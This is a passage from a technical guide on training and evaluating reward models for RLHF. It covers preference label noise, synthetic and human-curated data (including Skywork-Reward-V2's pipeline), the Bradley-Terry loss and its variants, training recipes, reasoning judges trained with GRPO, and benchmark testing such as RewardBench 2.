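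Taking a majority vote among three annotators raises the ceiling from 84% to about 93% in the first case. It doesn't help when annotators are guessing, because the majority of three guesses is no more consistent than a single guess.

### What to do with disputed pairs

The simplest approach is to drop ties and disputed pairs, as Wang and colleagues did. This removes noise but also evidence that some responses are about equally good.

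Another option is to keep the split vote as a "soft" label. If three of four annotators prefer response A, the target probability is 0.75, and the score difference that fits it exactly is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. A majority vote sets the target to 1 instead, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from four public datasets, each with 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons, for reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

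Agreement among annotators can also indicate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement this way on a dataset with four annotations per pair. Its scorer beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer by 3.0 points on RewardBench, and matched that scorer's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' response times were not a useful substitute for agreement. A developer who has already paid for several labels per pair therefore probably loses useful information by keeping only the majority verdict.

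### Labels from stronger models

A strong language model can label preference pairs for a small fraction of the cost of human labelling. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30, while one written and labelled by models costs one or two cents. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness examples. To label each synthetic pair, they sampled 32 judgments from a 32-billion-parameter model, shuffled the order of the responses and took the majority verdict.

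The researchers then trained policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, at equal cost. Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget where they tried both, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. Policies trained on human data kept improving as spending rose. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three policies beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, though none did on summarization. Splitting a budget between human and synthetic data generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

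Banerjee and colleagues trained policies rather than reward models. The policies first learned to imitate the chosen responses and were then trained with DPO, so the results depend on the quality of the responses as well as the labels. A reward model doesn't imitate responses, so wrong labels may affect it more. The study is still a good reason to vet human data before paying for more of it, because policies trained on one popular dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, ended up worse than before training.

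Model labels also contain the judge's errors. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which labelled several well-known datasets, scored only 86.0% on RewardBench and tends to prefer its own writing. Taking 32 votes doesn't correct a bias that all the votes share.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2's developers curated 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people check a small share of the data and used models to extend those judgments to the rest. They collected 40 million pairs, called SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs. The team removed duplicates and pairs that overlapped with benchmark prompts, then curated the remaining pairs in two stages.

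Stage 1 began with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. For each pair, a language model generated notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Human annotators used these notes to verify the label. They could consult search engines and AI models, and have a model run code, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Liu and colleagues call the human-verified pairs "gold" and the model-labelled ones "silver".

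In each of the eight rounds that followed, they trained a scorer on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, a program then fetched similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more where the scorer had done badly. It fetched eight pairs if the scorer gave the correct response a probability p of 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, otherwise. For example, it fetched four pairs when p was 0.6 and one when p was 0.95.

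A group of strong language models labelled the new pairs, guided by human judgments in the form of up to eight similar gold pairs included in their instructions. Each model voted several times, and the votes were combined across models. Human annotators added more gold pairs over the rounds. Stage 1 produced about 1 million pairs.

Stage 2 processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. Liu and colleagues trained a second scorer on the gold pairs alone. They kept a pair if its original label matched the result from this gold scorer and also the result from either the best Stage 1 scorer or the language-model judges. For example, if a public dataset had marked the twelve-minute egg as the better answer, a good gold scorer would rate the other answer higher, and they would drop the pair. The full process kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

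Many of the discarded pairs seem to have been mislabelled, and could be used with their labels reversed. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two older Skywork scorers were the filter, people agreed with only 71% and 60%, so filtering by agreement appears to work only if the scorers are reliable. An experimental 8B scorer that also trained on reversed pairs from the discarded pool gained 2.8 points across seven benchmarks.

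### How much each step contributed

Liu and colleagues tested parts of this process separately, always starting from a scorer trained on the seed data. The gains are in points of average benchmark score.

| Added to the seed data | Setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million uncurated pairs | Early version with 16 million pairs | None |
| Pairs filtered by models alone | First round of Stage 1 | 0.1 |
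| Pairs filtered by people | First round of Stage 1 | 2.3 |
| People who saw only the conversation and responses | Separate annotation test | 0.4 |
| People who also saw the model's notes | Separate annotation test | 1.1 |
| People who followed the full protocol | Separate annotation test | 3.2 |

Showing the models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over plain model labelling, again in the first round. The team lacked the resources to rerun the entire process without each component, so it isn't clear that these gains would add up over eight rounds. However, in a longer test on the early version, the scorer trained with human guidance averaged 79.0 after eight rounds of filtering, compared with 74.2 for the one trained without it.

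In the annotation test, the same people labeled three different sets of pairs. Reward models trained on those sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the gain of 0.4 from human labels alone could be chance. The gain of 3.2 is too large to be chance, and it came from people who had a search engine, an AI assistant and clear instructions, which is rather different from what "human feedback" usually means.

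The combination of models, human curation and retrieved examples also agreed most often with the gold labels, reproducing them on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. Unaided people reproduced 81% and 76%, and models alone 75% and 63%. However, the gold labels came from annotators using AI tools, which probably favours methods that work in a similar way.

The process also favours questions with clear answers, because annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. For questions of taste, a dataset cleaned like this may make people's preferences look more consistent than they are.

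### How much data a small scorer needs

An 8B scorer trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version of the data, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the previous best open scorer, which has 70B parameters. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues trained a scorer on nearly all the popular public datasets combined, it averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. HelpSteer3 alone reached 68.2.

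Human verification on this scale is expensive but feasible for a small team. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, they would have completed roughly 100,000 in total, about the number of gold pairs that Liu and colleagues recommend.

Very small models stop benefiting from more data sooner. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model to predict human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Its average accuracy rose from 60.4% with a tenth of the dataset to 64.8% with three tenths, then levelled off at about 65% with larger shares. The model may have been too small to learn more, or noise in the labels may have hidden further progress.

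A scorer with a narrow purpose also needs less training data. Yuan and colleagues trained their 0.6B and 4B scorers on answers to fewer than 4,200 questions, with a stronger model grading the answers. They used each scorer to pick the best of 16 answers to new questions about culturally appropriate behaviour. The answers their scorers chose averaged 3.87 and 3.92 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.83 for a general 70B scorer, 3.69 for Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B scorer (trained on 26 million pairs), and 3.60 for random choice.

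The same model graded both the training answers and the test, which gave the cultural scorers an advantage. But they also won on a second benchmark with its own grading, where every general scorer in the comparison did worse than random choice. A few thousand questions on the right subject were evidently more useful for training than millions of pairs on other subjects.

### Matching the pairs to the policy

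The responses in the training pairs should also resemble those the reward model will later score. If the starting policy writes only short answers, pairs sampled from it will include no long, padded ones. A reward model that learns from these pairs to reward extra detail may keep rewarding it even when it is only padding.

Collecting more preference pairs from the starting policy doesn't stop a scorer from becoming less accurate as the policy changes. A scorer can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best fit for the responses in the dataset. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the best fit for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best for a later policy's, even with unlimited pairs. Small scorers may be more affected because they have less capacity to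 fit both.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained 8B scorers on pairs of responses written either by the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or by Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then used each scorer to train the policy with GRPO. The policy's win rate was 26.8% with its own pairs, 22.4% with Gemini's and 30.7% with both. The gain from combining them may be partly superficial, because GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged the win rates, and the combined data was no better than the policy's own pairs on a separate health benchmark.

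Preference pairs generated by the current policy aren't always the best training data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) finds that such pairs lowered the performance of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and argues that the diversity and quality of the responses also matter. This result may not apply to reward models, because DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs.

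For code, a training run can supply suitable preference pairs as a by-product. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained a policy with GRPO on 24,000 programming problems and saved the solutions it wrote during training. It labelled a solution good if it passed every test and bad otherwise. It also used code written for a different problem as a bad answer, so that the reward model would learn to check whether the code fits the question.

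Where no tests exist, developers have to collect new labels as the policy changes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced this practice, which it called iterated online RLHF. Anthropic's team repeatedly collected comparisons of the latest policies' responses and trained a new reward model each time. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to one trained on fixed data, but these policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings.

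*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of combining old and new preference pairs. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and a 7B model labelled them. The team then retrained the scorer from its original base model and used it to train the policy. Keeping all the earlier pairs worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round, though it lengthens each round of scorer training. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The scorers had only 70 or 160 million parameters, and the labels were simulated, so the best number of rounds could differ in a real project.

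Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid collecting new labels by retraining the reward model on the old pairs with different weights. A pair gets more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to write its two responses. If the chosen response has become three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In summarization with a 1B policy, this raised the win rate under a gold evaluator from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%.

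Much of that gain may come from the method's other change, which is to measure KL divergence from the most recent policy instead of the first. This lets the policy move further. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The method also heavily flattens the weights to keep a few pairs from dominating. Reweighting requires the starting policy's probability for every response, so it is better suited to pairs a developer has generated with a known policy than to public data from many unknown models.

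## Training the scorer

During training, a program scores both responses in a preference pair, computes a loss that measures how badly the scores fit the label, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss slightly. Most scalar reward models use the same loss function, which follows from the Bradley-Terry model.

### Deriving the loss

Bradley-Terry turns two scores into a probability, so a scorer assigns a probability to every label in the training data. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, means choosing the weights that make the actual labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

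A product of thousands of numbers below 1 is too small for a computer to store, so the program takes its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. It then flips the sign, so that a better fit gives a smaller number, and averages over the pairs. Each pair contributes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the probability of the label is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the scores swapped, the probability is 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

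The loss also determines how much each pair affects the weights. If the model assigns probability p to the label, the update pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with a strength of 1 − p.

| Chosen score | Rejected score | Probability of the label | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
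| −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the scorer gets wrong, which is efficient if the labels are right. But if a labeler accidentally marked the twelve-minute egg as the better answer, a good scorer would score the other answer much higher, and training would push the scores toward the wrong order with nearly the maximum strength. Wrong labels on easy pairs do the most damage, which is one reason to clean the data.

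For a single pair, scoring the preferred response further above the other always lowers the loss. Only disagreement among the labels on similar pairs keeps the gap finite. If 84% of those labels favour the same side, the average loss is lowest when the scorer gives that side a probability of 84%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7. But a scorer that memorises individual pairs can fit each label separately, so it can keep widening every gap.

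### The missing zero point

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the zero point remains arbitrary after training, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The gradients of the loss with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, so the loss never directly changes their average. The average can still drift because all the scores depend on the same weights.

For this reason, Rane and colleagues used their scores only for comparisons and attached no meaning to a score's sign. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained scorers with 70 to 410 million parameters. They reported differences between scores and used the same scorer for all the policies in a comparison.

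Developers can centre the scores after training by subtracting the average over a reference set. They can also do it during training by adding a small term to the loss:

λ(r_chosen + r_rejected)².

With λ at 0.01, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 add 0.01 × 1.6², or about 0.026, to the loss. This term pulls the scores towards 0.4 and −0.4, which have the same difference but sum to zero.

Centring scores around zero helps most with numerical precision and fixed thresholds. The common bfloat16 number format can represent only multiples of 0.5 near 100, so 100.2 and 100.0 become identical, but it can distinguish 0.2 from 0. A fixed penalty for unfinished answers is also easier to set when typical scores stay in a known range. Centring doesn't make scores comparable between prompts, because it pulls the average score of every pair towards zero, even when both answers are bad.

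It also doesn't limit extreme scores. To limit them before using their cultural scorer for GRPO, Yuan and colleagues subtracted the median score on a validation set from each score, divided by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect, and passed the result through a sigmoid. If the median is 2 and the spread is 1.5, a score of 5 becomes 0.88 and a score of 11 becomes 0.998, so the outlier gets very little extra reward.

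### Margins, ratings and ties

The plain loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label. A margin m tells them apart:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the push has a strength of 0.31 when there is no margin. A "much better" label with a margin of 1 raises it to 0.55, so training widens the gap further. Margins make sense when annotators consistently graded the strength of their preferences. Otherwise they add noise. With margins, the sigmoid of the score difference also no longer estimates the share of people who would prefer the higher-scoring response.

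The scorer can also be trained to predict ratings directly, with squared error as the loss. A score of 3.2 for a response rated 4 then gives a loss of 0.64. Regression gives the scores a fixed zero and scale, and it can learn from a single response without a second one for comparison. It suits data with careful ratings of separate qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. However, one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and regression treats that difference as a difference in quality. Comparing only responses graded by the same person avoids this problem.

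Yuan and colleagues had responses graded from 1 to 5 but converted the grades to pairs, because the grades rank responses but don't measure how far apart they are. For example, four responses graded 5, 4, 4 and 2 give five pairs and one tie, which they dropped. The conversion loses some information, since a pair graded 5 and 2 counts the same as a pair graded 5 and 4.

Developers can reasonably drop ties that reflect indecision and keep ties between equally good responses, with a soft label of 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the gradient on each has a size of 0.19 and moves them towards each other. A fuller model treats a tie as a third outcome. If d is the first response's score minus the second's and t is a threshold, the first response wins with probability σ(d − t), the second wins with probability σ(−d − t), and the remaining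 probability is for a tie. For d = 0.8 and t = 0.5, these are about 57%, 21% and 21%. This model is most useful when many questions have several equally good answers.

It isn't clear that any of these changes makes a better general-purpose scorer. Liu and colleagues compared scorers derived from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The original Skywork scorer had the best average, and every variant with a modified loss fell behind, though some gaps were small. Another scorer built on the same model averaged 71.0 across seven benchmarks, against 71.2 for the original. They limit the finding to this series. They also compared finished models from different developers, which is weaker evidence than training the same model with several losses. Still, they used the plain loss for all of Skywork-Reward-V2 and gained several points from better data, so a developer with limited time should probably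 work on the labels first.

### Scores at every token

An ordinary scalar reward model is trained only on its score at the last token, so its scores at earlier positions are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) introduced Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, which makes these earlier scores usable. With this method, the score partway through a response should equal the average final score of responses that begin the same way. For example, the score should already be low after "boil it for twelve minutes".

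The method keeps the plain loss and adds two terms for each response. The lookahead term is the sum of squared differences between each earlier score and the final one. The smoothness term is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring scores. Suppose a response has four tokens, with scores of 0.5, 0.9, −0.2 and −0.4. The lookahead term is 0.9² + 1.3² + 0.2² = 2.54, and the smoothness term is 0.4² + 1.1² + 0.2² = 1.41. With Nikulkov's weights of 0.01 and 0.1, the two terms add about 0.17 to the loss.

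Both terms use squared error because the prediction that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes. In each difference, the program treats the later score as a fixed target, so training moves earlier scores towards later ones and fits the final score to the preference label. When Nikulkov let the final score move in the lookahead term too, its accuracy began to fall at a lower weight on that term.

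Nikulkov trained scorers on about 72,000 pairs of responses and tested them on the remaining 8,000. In one test, the scorers received only the first half of each response and predicted which full response people had preferred.

| Base model | Full response, plain loss | Full response, new loss | Halfway, plain loss | Halfway, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
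| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.7 |

The method barely changed accuracy on full responses, so it offers little to someone who only ranks finished answers, but it helps locate where an answer went wrong. In one example, a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The new scorer's running score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as later numbers were correct, while the ordinary scorer's fluctuated throughout. The running score can also serve as the value function in PPO.

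The benefit is smaller for the smallest models. On the halfway test, a rival method based on DPO reached 73.6% at 0.6B and 75.3% at 1.7B, well above Nikulkov's method, but it lost about six points on full responses. Larger weights can also reduce accuracy. With the lookahead term alone on Llama 8B, full-response accuracy fell from 92.7% at a weight of 0.01 to 88.3% at 0.1 and 72.8% at 1. Even at good settings, the partial scores only approximate the averages they are meant to represent.

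### Training recipes

The recipes below all use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, except Nikulkov's, which adds two terms. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of pairs each update averages over. The last row shows a much larger scorer for contrast.

| Scorer | Training pairs | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues, 70M to 410M | Good text paired with damaged copies | LoRA adapters plus the whole score layer, two passes, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
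| Yuan and colleagues, 0.6B and 4B | Graded answers to 3,521 questions, turned into pairs | All weights trained, ties dropped |
| Liu and colleagues, 0.6B to 8B | 26 million | Batch of 10,240, constant learning rate, up to 16,000 tokens |
| Nikulkov, 0.6B to 8B | About 72,000 | One pass, batch of 32, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rane and colleagues, 1B | 8,000 | Frozen model with a trained head, three passes, batch of 8, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
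| A scorer built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82,000 | One pass, batch of 256, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Rane and colleagues use a learning rate 20 times Nikulkov's and 100 times the 72B scorer's. A high rate is less risky when training updates only the new head, because it can't damage what the language model learned in pretraining. If training updates the whole network, the same rate could erase much of that knowledge.

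Liu and colleagues began with batches of 256 pairs and a learning rate that fell steadily to the end of the run, then switched to batches of 10,240 and a constant rate. Final accuracy didn't change, but training converged sooner and took about 35% less compute. One pass through 26 million pairs takes about 2,500 updates with the large batch and over 100,000 with the small one. Because the learning rate schedule also changed, the larger batch may not account for all of the reduction in compute. Batches of 10,240 also make no sense for a small dataset such as Rane and colleagues' 8,000 pairs, which wouldn't fill one batch.

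### One pass or two

Developers have usually trained reward models for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data, to keep them from memorising the labels. Rankings increase this risk because they repeat responses. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model is trained on it eight times in one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues found that scattering those pairs through the dataset caused overfitting within a single epoch, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

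Malik and colleagues trained 7B and 8B scorers for one, two and three epochs and compared their average scores on RewardBench 2.

| Base model and data | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 8B, Tulu data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 8B, Skywork data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
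| Qwen 7B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest. A third epoch never improved on the second. Malik and colleagues list two scorers with the same base model, data and settings that scored 60.0 and 59.1, so some of the gains are too small to trust. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points on Tulu data are probably real, but the 0.3-point gain for Qwen could easily be chance.

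The learning rate mattered more than the number of epochs. After two epochs on Tulu data, the scorer trained at 3 × 10⁻⁶ was 10.6 points ahead of the one trained at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two epochs produced the best scorer for eight of the eighteen combinations of base model and data. For the 72B scorer in the recipe table, one epoch gave better results than longer training. It is sensible to find a good learning rate first, then try a second epoch and keep it only if accuracy on held-out pairs improves.

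### Training a verdict model

A verdict model learns by supervised fine-tuning on one-token answers, "A" or "B". The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct letter. If the model puts almost no probability on other tokens, this is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "A" and "B" replacing the difference between two scores. A probability of 0.69 on the correct letter gives a loss of 0.37, as before.

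Each pair can supply two training examples, one for each order of the responses. The right letter changes with the order, so a model that always picks the first response gets half the examples wrong. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used both orders to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models to judge short stories.

Raychev and colleagues first trained a 32B verdict model, the gold evaluator, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, taking the story with more votes as the better one. It matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs, and trained verdict models and reasoning judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these new labels. They trained the verdict models with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

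### Training a reasoning judge

Supervised fine-tuning is harder to apply to a reasoning judge, because preference data contains verdicts but no reasoning to imitate. GRPO needs only the verdicts. For each pair of responses, Raychev and colleagues had the judge write eight judgments and gave each a reward of 1 if it ended in the right verdict and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment gets (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about 0.58, and each wrong one gets about −1.73. Training then makes the tokens of the right judgments more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every result is zero and the verdicts provide no training signal.

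The program also gave right judgments an extra point if the majority was correct in both orders of the responses, to discourage position bias. The bonus had no effect because it doubled the reward of every right judgment in a group. This also doubled the average and the standard deviation, so the values stayed at 0.58 and −1.73. A bonus changes what GRPO learns only if it separates judgments within the same group.

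Raychev and colleagues compared four versions of the 4B reasoning judge by how often they agreed with the gold evaluator:

| 4B reasoning judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.0% |
| STaR: imitates its own reasoning that led to right verdicts | 60.7% |
| Distillation: imitates reasoning from a 32B model | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

The two imitation methods train the judge to produce reasoning that looks right, whereas GRPO also penalises reasoning that leads to the wrong verdict, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison covers one model size and one kind of writing, and Raychev and colleagues don't present it as an exhaustive test of training methods.

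The 83.2% figure is the 4B judge's agreement with the gold evaluator, not with readers. The gold evaluator matched Reddit votes only 79% of the time. If the two models' errors were independent, the 4B judge would match the votes on about 69% of pairs.

At all five sizes, the reasoning judges trained with GRPO agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the verdict models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Taking a majority vote over 5 or 16 judgments raised agreement slightly further. The two groups differ in training method as well as output, so the advantage may not come from the reasoning. Judges that were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs didn't always produce better policies when they labeled the policies' training data.

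### Signs of a failed run

A loss that stays near 0.69, the value when both responses get equal scores, is the simplest sign that the scorer has learned nothing. The cause is often a bug, such as reading the score from a padding token or leaving the new head out of training. Rane and colleagues' frozen scorer did only slightly better than guessing on its own training pairs, a sign of underfitting that more passes over the data alone would be unlikely to fix.

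Overfitting shows up as training accuracy far above held-out accuracy. If the labels are so noisy that a perfect scorer could match only 84% of them, a model with 95% training accuracy has memorized labeling mistakes. The held-out pairs should come from different prompts than the training pairs. Otherwise the scorer may already have seen one of the two responses, and the test will miss the overfitting. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did when curating their data.

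Accuracy may not reveal a change in the scale of the scores, because it depends only on which response scores higher. Suppose a scorer ranks 80% of held-out pairs correctly, with a gap of 0.8 between the scores in every pair, giving an average loss of 0.53. If further training multiplies all the scores by five, accuracy stays at 80%, but the loss rises to 0.82 because the incorrectly ranked pairs now have a gap of 4 in the wrong direction. Plotting held-out loss next to accuracy shows the change, as does tracking the mean and spread of scores on a fixed set of responses. The scale also matters in PPO, where a fivefold increase makes a fixed KL penalty five times weaker relative to the score.

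A scorer can also look accurate because it has learned to prefer long answers. People often choose the longer response for good reasons, so a correlation between length and score isn't proof of a fault. A better check is to measure accuracy separately on held-out pairs where the chosen response is longer and on those where it is shorter. For example, if the chosen response is longer in 70% of pairs, and the scorer gets 90% of those right but only 45% of the others, its overall accuracy is 76.5% even though it does worse than chance when the shorter response is the better one.

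Training data can teach a scorer to favour longer responses. Haque and colleagues made a third of their rejected texts by cutting good ones short, so that the scorer would learn to penalise text that stops too early. The rejected text in each of these pairs is shorter, so a scorer could rank them all correctly by length alone. Adding pairs in which the better response is shorter would remove that shortcut.

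## Testing the scorer before it is used

Tests that take less compute than training a policy can catch many bad scorers, but a scorer can do well on them and still produce a poor policy when used for training.

### Pairwise accuracy and its margin of error

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the scorer rates the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50%, and disagreement among labelers keeps even a perfect scorer below 100%.

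A developer should set aside whole prompts for the test before forming any pairs, so that no training prompts end up in it. Rewordings of the same question should go on the same side of the split.

A test on 1,000 pairs measures a scorer's accuracy only to within a few percentage points. If a scorer is right with probability p on each of N independent pairs, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.8 and N = 1,000, that is 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator matched 79% of 1,000 held-out labels, which is consistent with a true rate from about 76% to 82%.

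The margin of error is wider if many pairs share a prompt. Ranking nine responses to a prompt produces 36 pairs, so 1,000 pairs might cover only 28 prompts, and a scorer that happens to do well on those subjects will look better than it is. Calculating the error by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs accounts for this.

Comparing two scorers on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on separate sets, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. Suppose one scorer is right on 82% of 1,000 pairs and the other on 80%. If they disagree on 100 pairs, with the first right on 60 and the second on 40, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If they disagree on only 30 pairs and the split is 25 to 5, the same two-point lead is convincing.

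Even a small test can identify a useless scorer. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, used 200 held-out comparisons. Language models without reward training matched people's preferences on 43% to 52% of them, and using such a model as the reward made the policy worse. After training, the best scorer, with 4 billion parameters, reached 83%. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the test is precise enough to reject the untrained models but not to choose between two good scorers.

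### Why a random pair is too easy

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both use a scorer to compare responses from a single policy, many of which are close in quality. The two best responses in a large group usually differ less in quality than two picked at random.

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve. Two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the best two of sixteen differ by only 0.48. If a scorer ranks 80% of random pairs correctly and its errors also follow a bell curve, it will rank the best two correctly only about two times in three.

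Test pairs can be easier still when the two responses come from different models. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, point out that benchmark builders often take the good response from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, so a scorer can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, avoided this by sampling 32 responses to each prompt from the same model and pairing correct ones with incorrect ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an 8B scorer from the first Skywork series gets 93.1% on RewardBench but 62.5% on these pairs. On the coding pairs, a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 49%, no better than guessing.

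### RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench*, which it called the first benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. Many models soon scored near the top. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably improve results on newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

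Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the first RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. The team checked that none of the prompts appeared in twenty common tests of language models, which a scorer might already have learned. In five of the six domains, the scorer must give the highest score to the one correct response among four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

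| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It avoids factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that the other three fulfil |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
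| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct |

Scorers average about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a scorer to rate the correct response above three incorrect ones. If the three comparisons were independent, a scorer with 80% pairwise accuracy would get 0.8³, or 51%, of questions right. The real figure is usually higher, because a correct response that scores well above one incorrect response is likely to score above the others too.

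The Ties domain combines two tests. The first is whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score exceeds the spread among the correct scores. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and the scorer gives "red" 2.1, "green" 1.8, "blue" 1.6 and "brown" 0.9. It passes both tests, because the gap is 0.7 and the spread is 0.5. If "red" had scored 3.1, the spread would be 1.5 and the scorer would fail the second test. Reinforcement learning with that scorer would push the policy more strongly towards always answering "red" than away from answering "brown".

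The final score is the plain average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 in Focus. This makes the average noisier than you would expect from 1,865 prompts. For a typical 8B scorer, the margin of error is roughly 2.4 points overall and nearly 8 on precise instruction following alone. The test takes only about eight minutes to run for an 8B scorer.

### Other benchmarks

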